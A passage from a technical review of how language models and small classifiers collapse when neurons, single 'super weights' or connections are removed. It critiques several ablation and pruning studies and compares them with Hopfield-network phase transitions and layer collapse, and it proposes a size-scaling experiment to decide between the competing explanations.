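Further training can also change how many neurons must be zeroed to cause collapse. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct collapses after seven, but the 70B Llama model that DeepSeek made by training it further collapses after three. However, zeroing the same seven neurons also ruined two earlier 70B versions of Llama 3, so at least part of the vulnerability persists across versions.

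### What the random curves cover

Random masking would be a better test of a critical fraction, since it doesn't depend on a ranking. Qin and colleagues averaged ten random-masking trials for each of their three largest models and found gradual curves, but the curves end at 1,000 neurons. That is less than 0.0001% of the 1.1 billion neurons in each model, so the curves could not show a threshold at 10% or 30%.

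The averages may also hide abrupt changes in single runs. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing 1,000 random neurons in an earlier step of the feed-forward parts gave an average perplexity of 113 over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 191. The intact model's perplexity was 18. If 80 runs had a perplexity of 18 and the other 20 had 490, the average and standard deviation would be almost the same. The study doesn't show the individual runs, so we can't tell whether the damage was spread evenly across them or came from a minority in which important neurons were zeroed.

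(The appendix's figures for random masking in another feed-forward step, the gate projection, match the main text's figures for ranked masking, so they are probably a copying error.)

### Zero, half and reversed activations

Qin and colleagues did not test replacing the activations with means, resampled values or optimal constants, so the zeros themselves may cause the collapse. They did test one alternative in their appendix, multiplying the critical activations by a factor. The table gives the resulting increase in loss, in nats.

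| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 0 | 13.5 | 7.9 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

They ran this test to confirm that zeros do the most damage. The last row shows that reversing the sign of the activations does far less damage than setting them to zero, even though it changes them by twice as much. If later layers needed the exact values, reversal should do at least as much harm, so the result suggests that the models mainly need these activations to be large in magnitude.

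Massive activations have the same property. Sun and colleagues found that zeroing them ruins a model, while replacing them with their means does almost no harm. The sudden damage between factors of 0.5 and 0.3 also resembles the effect of normalisation, where a very large entry dominates the others until it has nearly vanished. If the critical neurons produce massive activations, that could also explain the subset results, because any one of the four might keep the activation large enough. Replacing the critical neurons' outputs with their means would test this hypothesis.

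Qin and colleagues believe they have ruled out an explanation based on unusually large values. They repeated the experiment with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers and got nearly the same perplexities. This rules out rounding errors, but a model can depend on a massive activation at any precision. They also report that the average change in RMSNorm values was exactly zero. If they measured the overall size of the normalised list, that result is uninformative, because normalisation keeps that size nearly constant even when one entry vanishes and all the others grow.

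### Scores of exactly zero

After masking, three models of about 70 billion parameters scored exactly zero on all seven benchmarks. Guessing would score higher on multiple-choice questions, averaging 25% on GPQA Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions each have four options.

Part of the reason is the strict answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model had to write "The answer is (X)" within 50 tokens, and masked Llama models wrote only strings of backslashes. The short limit may also have lowered intact models' scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, trained to reason at length before it answers, scored only 19% on GPQA Diamond before any masking.

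The zeros on some other benchmarks are harder to attribute to the scoring method. On MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, a response passed if it contained at least two of six signs of mathematical reasoning, such as an arithmetic symbol or the word "therefore", even if the answer was wrong. Intact models passed on more than 90% of the problems and masked models on none. The masked models had lost the ability to write usable text, but these scores don't measure whether they could still tell a right option from a wrong one.

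### Super weights

In some models, the smallest known cut set is a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Meta's Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, an increase in loss of 5.4 nats per token, and the model wrote gibberish. Zeroing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than this one, raised perplexity only to 6.08. They call such weights super weights and found at most six in any model they tested.

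Qin and colleagues argue that removing super weights only reduces accuracy, whereas removing critical neurons destroys language ability. Much of this difference comes from how the models were scored. Yu and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice benchmarks, on which a model that writes gibberish still scores near chance. Removing super weights lowered average accuracy on their seven benchmarks from 70% to 35%, compared with about 29% for guessing. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage without being given options, accuracy fell from 74% to 0.5%.

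In a replication, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed known super weights in five models. Their results show how far apart the two kinds of score can be. ARC-Easy is a set of four-option school science questions.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
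| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

All five models collapse by perplexity, but OLMo-7B keeps most of its accuracy. Its loss rose by 8.4 nats and its accuracy fell by 13 percentage points, whereas Phi-3-mini's loss rose by 5.9 nats and its accuracy fell by 48 points. A set of weights can therefore be a cut set for writing text but not for choosing between options. Mistral-7B clearly has a single point of failure. In the other four models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed all of the chosen weights together, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those weights are necessary.

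They also zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in each of five other models, with no measurable effect, and concluded that super weights are not universal. This is weak evidence, because a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, as the 7,000 harmless weights in Llama-7B show. Qin and colleagues found critical neurons in versions of three of the same models, including Llama-3.2-1B. Yu and colleagues located super weights by looking for a spike in both the input and output of a down-projection, and nobody seems to have applied that method to these five models.

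A super weight multiplies an input that is already large, and the product becomes a massive activation. Zeroing the weight in Llama-7B shrank this activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation but left the weight at zero, average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, recovering about two-fifths of the accuracy lost. Perplexity fell only from 1,211 to 721, which reversed a tenth of the increase in cross-entropy, measured in nats.

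The accuracy figure may be too high as well. On two of the seven benchmarks, the partly restored model scores the same as the intact model to two decimal places, which is surprising for a model with a perplexity of 721. On the other five, the recovery is about 31%. The massive activation therefore explains only part of the harm.

Whether a model has super weights may depend on its design. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for them in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks called experts. Of the models tested, only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text after weights were removed. It still scored above chance on 570 MMLU questions when Wesel compared only the probabilities of the four option letters. Its super weights were in the same three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts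 Large Language Models* had identified as indispensable. Wesel suggests that most mixture-of-experts models spread their work more evenly because training penalises heavy use of a few experts, but hasn't tested this explanation.

### Five neurons or several thousand

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* compares two models that describe images, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, each with about 7 billion parameters. LLaVA collapsed after losing four neurons in the down-projection or five in the gate projection, for all ten kinds of object shown in the images. InstructBLIP collapsed after losing between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons, depending on the projection and the object. The paper concludes that InstructBLIP is more robust.

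However, the researchers searched the two models differently. They ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone, and InstructBLIP's by activation size multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss. They removed neurons one at a time from LLaVA and 100 at a time from InstructBLIP. They acknowledge that the sets they found may not be minimal.

Another reason to doubt the large counts is that InstructBLIP may have a single point of failure that the search missed. It writes its text with Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B. Llama-7B has a super weight, and Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions leaves its super weights in the same place.

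LLaVA's critical neurons are in its second and second-to-last layers. Its language model is a fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, whose massive activations appear and fade at about the same depths. This fits the idea that the critical neurons create massive activations and later cancel them, although the researchers did not test it.

This study's definition of collapse also favours sudden changes. Qin and colleagues compared perplexity with that of the intact model, but this study required it to rise tenfold from one step to the next and the text-image match score to fall to 22 or below. A model whose perplexity rose fivefold at every step would never meet this criterion, no matter how poor its output became. For InstructBLIP, each step removes 100 neurons, so a steep but gradual decline within a step would look like a jump. Ranking both models in both ways, and removing one neuron at a time near the collapse,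 would show how much of the difference comes from the search.

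## Pruned networks and the case for a phase transition

Physicists proved long ago that one simple neural network loses its memory in a phase transition when it stores too many patterns or loses too many connections. A 2026 study claims that small image classifiers collapse in a similar way when researchers prune them.

### A memory network with a known threshold

A Hopfield network stores patterns and recalls a whole pattern from a corrupted version. It has N neurons, each with the value +1 or −1, and a connection between every pair. The strength of the connection between neurons i and j is

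Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) × Σ ξᵢξⱼ

where the sum runs over the stored patterns and ξᵢ is the value of neuron i in a pattern. To recall a pattern, each neuron repeatedly adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total. The order parameter is the overlap m between the network's final state and the stored pattern, which is 1 for perfect recall and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated how many patterns the network can store as N goes to infinity, with the load α, the number of patterns divided by N, held fixed. Recall works up to α = 0.138, so a network of 10,000 neurons can store about 1,380 patterns. At this load m is still 0.967, so fewer than 2% of the neurons are wrong. Above this load, the equations have no solution with m greater than zero.

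Deleting connections lowers the limit. Mimura, Kimoto and Okada, in *Synapse efficiency diverges due to synaptic pruning following over-growth*, build on an analysis by Sompolinsky and show that random deletion acts like extra noise in each neuron's input. If a fraction c of the connections survives, then for patterns with equal numbers of +1 and −1

m = erf(m / (σ√2)), with σ² = α × [1/(1 − U)² + (1 − c)/c]

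σ is the size of the noise relative to a perfect signal, and erf(x/√2) is the probability that a normally distributed number lies within x standard deviations of its mean. The term containing U, where U = √(2/π) × exp(−m²/(2σ²))/σ, is the noise from the other stored patterns, and (1 − c)/c is the noise that deletion adds. The capacity is the largest α for which m can be above zero.

Mimura and colleagues also solved the case in which the weakest connections are removed first, as in most pruning. The table gives the capacities that follow from their equations.

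| Connections kept | Capacity, random deletion | Capacity, weakest deleted first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.138N | 0.138N |
| 50% | 0.087N | 0.131N |
| 25% | 0.054N | 0.111N |
| 10% | 0.028N | 0.079N |

A network with a load of 0.10 therefore fails after losing about 38% of its connections at random, or about 82% if the weakest go first. There is a threshold in both cases, and with random deletion m is still 0.95 just before the failure.

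This is a phase transition because m jumps in the limit of infinite size, and the jump stays at the same fraction of connections however large the network is. However, the recall states no longer have the lowest energy above a load of 0.051, so at 0.138 the network loses a metastable state, much as supercooled water does when it suddenly freezes. The energy barriers around these states grow in proportion to N, so in a large network they last long enough to be useful. The calculation also assumes replica symmetry, a simplification that fails at zero temperature, and Amit and colleagues expect the true limit to be slightly higher than 0.138.

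The proof was possible because a formula sets every weight and the number of patterns grows with the network. A network of 20,000 neurons is therefore a larger version of the same system as one with 10,000 at the same load. In a classifier trained on a fixed set of images, the weights are learned and the number of images doesn't grow with the network.

### Five thousand pruning steps

In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) trained two small networks, a four-layer fully connected network (FC4) and a five-layer convolutional network (CNN5), on MNIST (handwritten digits) and KMNIST (Japanese characters), which have ten classes each. Before pruning, FC4 correctly classified 97.03% of the MNIST images and 86.06% of the KMNIST images, while CNN5 correctly classified 99.05% and 92.52%.

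They then removed the weakest connections in 5,000 equal steps, retraining the rest after each step. They could remove up to 98% of the connections with little loss of accuracy. On MNIST, FC4's accuracy collapsed when fewer than 1% of the connections were left. On KMNIST, it began to decline earlier and more gradually, and collapsed at about 1.2%. CNN5 behaved similarly.

Besides accuracy, Pesce and colleagues measured two kinds of entropy. Prediction entropy is

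PE = −Σ fᵢ ln fᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of test images that the network assigns to class i. It is ln 10, or 2.30, if the network uses all ten classes equally, and zero if it puts every image in the same class. Outcome entropy applies the same formula to the probabilities the network gives for a single image, then averages over images. It is low when the network is confident, whether or not it is right.

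They fitted accuracy A and prediction entropy as powers of the distance from a critical density of connections p_c:

A ∝ (p − p_c)^μ and PE ∝ (p − p_c)^θ

They concluded that the collapse is a continuous phase transition and that the similar exponents suggest a common universality class, meaning that different networks share the same critical behaviour.

### How strong is the evidence?

The study prunes in much finer steps than most pruning experiments, removing 0.02% of the original connections at a time. The last 1% takes 50 steps, so coarse steps can't explain the drop. Accuracy and prediction entropy also fall at the same point, and the surviving weights change most just before the network stops working.

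This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Accuracy and prediction entropy are both calculated from the same predicted classes, so if a network starts to put every image in one class, both fall whatever the cause. The movement of the weights is a more independent measure, but each pruning step removes the same number of connections, which is a growing share of those left. That share rises from 0.02% at the start to 1.7% when 1.2% of the connections remain and 10% when 0.2% remain. Retraining would therefore have to make larger adjustments near the end even without a transition.

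A more basic problem is that the power law for accuracy goes to zero at p_c, whereas a classifier that guesses among ten balanced classes still scores 10%. Suppose the accuracy above chance follows an exact power law, A = 0.1 + B(p − p_c)^μ. On a log-log plot, the slope of A against p − p_c is μ × (A − 0.1)/A, which is 0.8μ at 50% accuracy and 0.5μ at 20%. A fit to A itself would therefore give the wrong exponent, the wrong critical density or both. Subtracting 0.1 before fitting would avoid this. Prediction entropy doesn't have this problem because it can reach zero.

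Pesce and colleagues could not determine the exponents reliably for FC4 on KMNIST because the data fluctuated too much, so three of the four combinations of network and dataset remain to support a claim of universality. They list the exponents in a supplementary table and describe them in the main text only as qualitatively consistent.

The outcome entropy did not level off when the other two measures reached their minimum. Pesce and colleagues infer that some information still passes from input to output and that further training might revive the network. This is at most weak evidence against a transition, since only the order parameter has to vanish at one. Their inference is also uncertain, because a network with no path from input to output gives the same probabilities for every image, and those probabilities can have any entropy. Checking whether the output still varies with the image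 would show whether information still passes through.

The most serious gap is that the main text reports no series of network sizes, which rules out a finite-size scaling analysis. FC4 and CNN5 have different designs, so they can't serve as a small and a large version of one system.

The critical density may not stay constant in wider networks. At a density of one per cent, a neuron with 1,000 possible inputs keeps about ten of them, while a neuron with 100 keeps only one. If classifying MNIST requires a certain number of connections rather than a certain fraction, p_c will fall towards zero as the network grows. In a Hopfield network with a fixed load, by contrast, the number of patterns to store grows with the network.

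### When a layer runs out of connections

Pruning can also disconnect a network. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, studied layer collapse, in which a pruning method removes every weight in one layer while other layers still have weights it could remove instead. No signal can then pass through that layer, and training can't fix this. They pruned networks before training them, and found that accuracy after training dropped suddenly when a layer collapsed.

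A network with N weights in L layers can keep at least one weight in each layer as long as the compression ratio, the original number of weights divided by the number left, is no more than N/L. For 16 million weights in 16 layers this is one million. Most methods fail much earlier, and each has its own weak point:

- Random pruning thins all layers equally, so the layer with the fewest weights empties first.
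- Pruning by size before training empties the widest layers first, because the usual starting weights are smaller there.
- Methods that score weights by their effect on the loss empty the layer with the most weights first.

Tanaka and colleagues explain the last case with a conservation law. For a broad class of such scores, each layer's scores add up to the same total. A weight in a layer of two million therefore scores, on average, a thousandth as much as one in a layer of 2,000. As a result, a single cut-off for the whole network can remove the entire large layer.

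Pruning in many small rounds, with training in between, avoided layer collapse in their experiments. They suggest that training protects small layers by making their weights larger on average, while repeated scoring protects large layers as they shrink. The procedure of Pesce and colleagues has both features, so its layers are less likely to collapse early in pruning. Collapse is harder to avoid at very low densities. For example, a final layer with 100 inputs and ten outputs has 1,000 connections. If every layer keeps only 0.2% of its connections, the final layer keeps two, and at least eight of the ten classes receive no input.

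Two of their findings would fit this explanation. First, the weights changed most in the final layer, although Pesce and colleagues attribute this to the layer adapting to changes elsewhere. Second, when they randomly rewired the surviving connections but kept the number at each neuron, the networks could still learn, though less well than the original model. Networks with the same total number of connections placed completely at random couldn't learn. The distribution of connections among neurons therefore matters, and completely random placement may leave some essential neurons with none.

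An emptied layer differs from a collective transition in how the drop changes with size. In a layer of k connections that each survive with probability c, at least one remains with probability

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ ≈ 1 − exp(−ck)

For any k, the drop from 90% to 10% spans a 22-fold range of c, as it does with indispensable parts. In larger layers the drop moves to lower densities but keeps its shape on a logarithmic axis. If pruning follows a fixed ranking instead, the path breaks at one particular removal, so the drop is a single step at every layer size.

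Researchers can also look for an emptied layer by counting the surviving connections in each layer and checking whether any path still links the input to the output. They can then return a few connections to the emptied layer and retrain. If the network recovers, but adding the same number of connections elsewhere does not help, the cause was a broken path. A third check is to repeat the pruning with a minimum number of connections reserved for each layer. If the collapse now occurs at a much lower density, disconnection probably caused it.

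### What fine-tuning does to the curve

Pesce and colleagues report that without fine-tuning after each pruning step, performance falls quickly and the critical behaviour is obscured. Their curve therefore shows how few connections a network needs to learn the task when it is pruned gradually and fine-tuned along the way. An operator worried about hardware faults would need to know how much sudden damage a trained network can survive, which the curve doesn't show.

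Repair can also create a threshold. Suppose fine-tuning can compensate for losing up to 1% of the remaining connections per step, and any further damage accumulates. With 5,000 equal steps, each step exceeds that limit once fewer than 2% of the connections are left, so performance holds steady until then and falls afterwards. With 20,000 steps, performance would hold steady until 0.5% are left, so the apparent critical density would depend on the schedule. Repeating the experiment with a different number of steps, and with more training after each one, would show how far the collapse moves.

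Fine-tuning also makes the points on a curve depend on one another, because each network inherits its weights from the one before. An unlucky removal can affect every later point. Fifty points below 1% therefore provide much less independent evidence than fifty separately trained networks would. Seeing the real scatter requires several complete pruning runs from different random seeds.

(It does make a test for hysteresis possible. Researchers could put the connections back in reverse order, retraining after each step, and see whether the network recovers only at a clearly higher density than the one at which it failed.)

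### Studies that vary size

In *A Three-regime Model of Network Pruning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) made an earlier attempt to describe pruning in terms of phases. They trained a 20-layer image classifier for 10 to 160 passes through the data and pruned it to one of nine densities between 5% and 80%. They then retrained two copies of each pruned network with different random choices and measured the error of networks on a straight line between the two sets of weights. The error rose along this line in one regime and stayed low in another, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two regimes. A second boundary, based on how similar the two copies' outputs were, was smooth, and Zhou and colleagues state that it need not be a finite-size version of a phase transition.

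To predict whether longer or shorter training before pruning gives a better pruned network, they varied the width from half to eight times the standard size. The boundaries they drew describe the network after retraining. They did not test whether the sharp boundary narrows as the network grows.

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) come closer to testing damage in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, then switched off neurons at random without retraining. Each measurement averages 20 training runs, with 100 random sets of removed neurons per run. They also multiplied the surviving activations by 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of neurons removed. This keeps the average input to the next layer constant and so reduces one side effect of zero ablation.

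They varied the number of training images from 10,000 to 60,000. With light damage, networks trained on more images had a lower loss. With heavy damage, more training images made the loss higher. For networks that had lost 10% of their neurons at random during training, the loss curves crossed when about 60% of the neurons were missing in the test. Pan and colleagues call the two sides "eumentia" and "dementia" and propose a continuous transition between them, in which the loss depends on

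(p − p_c) × (ln N)^(1/σ)

where N is now the number of training images. The best fit gave σ = 0.8 ± 0.1.

This formula fits the data poorly. The reduced chi-squared (the average squared error relative to the measurement uncertainty) should be about 1, but it was 26.6, and above 100 for networks trained with more dropout. A conventional power of N, with exponent 1/8.1, fit about as well, at 27.4. Both formulas predict that the curves become only about 25% steeper over a sixfold range of N, so it is hard to distinguish them with these data.

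The scaling may also have a simpler explanation. Pan and colleagues found that the loss follows a power law N^a, where a is negative for light damage and positive for heavy damage. If a passes smoothly through zero at p_c, it is roughly b × (p − p_c) nearby for some constant b, and

N^a ≈ exp(b × (p − p_c) × ln N)

This is their formula with σ = 1, close to the values of 0.8 to 1.1 that they found. The curves would cross and roughly collapse onto one another even if no correlation length grew inside the network.

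More importantly, the size in this analysis is that of the training set, so the result shows how extra data changes a network's tolerance of damage, not whether larger networks fail more abruptly. Pan and colleagues also repeated their map with two to five hidden layers and with 50 to 200 neurons per layer, and found the same three regimes each time. (The third, "amentia", covers networks that lost so many neurons during training that they never learned.) The boundary between learning and never learning became sharper with width. For the boundary for damage after training, they report only that its position seems to settle as layers are added. They compared widths at a fixed depth from 100 to 200 neurons per layer, a range over which a band proportional to 1/√n would narrow by just 29%.

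Two other studies scale the network itself. *Phase Transitions in Image Denoising via Sparsely Coding Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses the number of neurons in a layer as the system size in finite-size scaling. *Connectivity determines the capability of sparse neural network quantum states* (2025) prunes networks that represent the quantum state of a magnet, on grids from 4 × 4 to 10 × 10 atoms. It finds a sharp drop in how well the pruned network matches the true state. In this experiment the task grows with the network, as in a Hopfield network. But the magnet is itself at a phase transition, so some of the dependence on size may come from the magnet rather than the pruning.

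### An experiment that could decide

With only a few changes, the experiment by Pan and colleagues would become a direct test. Researchers could train fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 64, 256, 1,024 or 4,096 neurons each, using 20 random seeds per width, and fix in advance how the learning rate and training time change with width. From the narrowest network to the widest, the band over which a majority vote among one layer's neurons falls from 90% to 10% reliability would shrink eightfold, from 0.16 to 0.02, which would be easy to detect.

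They would need one series in which all networks learn the same images and another in which the task grows with the network. In the second series, for example, each network could memorise a number of randomly labelled images proportional to its number of weights. If a threshold settles at a fixed fraction only in that series, the trained networks resemble Hopfield's, and a wide network with an easy task has more spare weights.

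For each of 100 removal orders per network, the experimenter assigns every hidden neuron a random number between 0 and 1 and removes all neurons whose number is below q. Raising q from 0 to 1 gives a complete curve for that order, and at each q the neurons still fail independently. Doing this once with removed neurons' outputs set to zero and once with them set to their mean activations would show whether the replacement matters. The networks should not be retrained in the main series.

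The researchers should record the loss, the margin and the accuracy above chance for every run, not only whether the network passes some mark, because a pass mark can produce a false threshold. If a continuous score falls linearly with q and varies less between runs in larger networks, the share of runs above any given mark drops more steeply as the networks grow, even though the average score declines as gradually as before. A phase transition requires the average score to fall more steeply in larger networks too.

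The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect of greater width on the drop | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Phase transition | The score itself falls over an ever narrower range, at a level of damage that settles | A peak in the variation between runs narrows around the same level |
| Gradual decline with a pass mark | Only the pass rate becomes steeper | The drop moves when the mark changes |
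| A few indispensable neurons | The drop stays broad, or slides towards zero damage without changing shape | The same neurons trigger it in most orders |
| An emptied layer | In random pruning of connections, the drop keeps its shape on a logarithmic axis | Restoring a few connections in one layer revives the network |
| Fine-tuning that can't keep up | No fixed prediction | The drop moves with the number of pruning steps |

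A positive result would support a transition over the range tested but would not prove one in the infinite limit, because slightly correlated failures could stop the narrowing at some width beyond 4,096. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers fitted the three smaller widths and published a prediction for the curve at 4,096 neurons before measuring it.

It would also help to run the whole analysis on Hopfield networks with a load of 0.10, which in theory fail when 38% of their connections are deleted at random. If the method can't find that threshold in networks of a few thousand neurons, its failure to find one in trained networks would be weak evidence that they have none. Once the method works on Hopfield networks, the researchers could repeat the experiment removing the weakest connections first, and then add fine-tuning after each step. Each change brings the experiment closer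 to the one by Pesce and colleagues, so comparing the results would show whether the collapse they found came from the network, the order of removal or the retraining.
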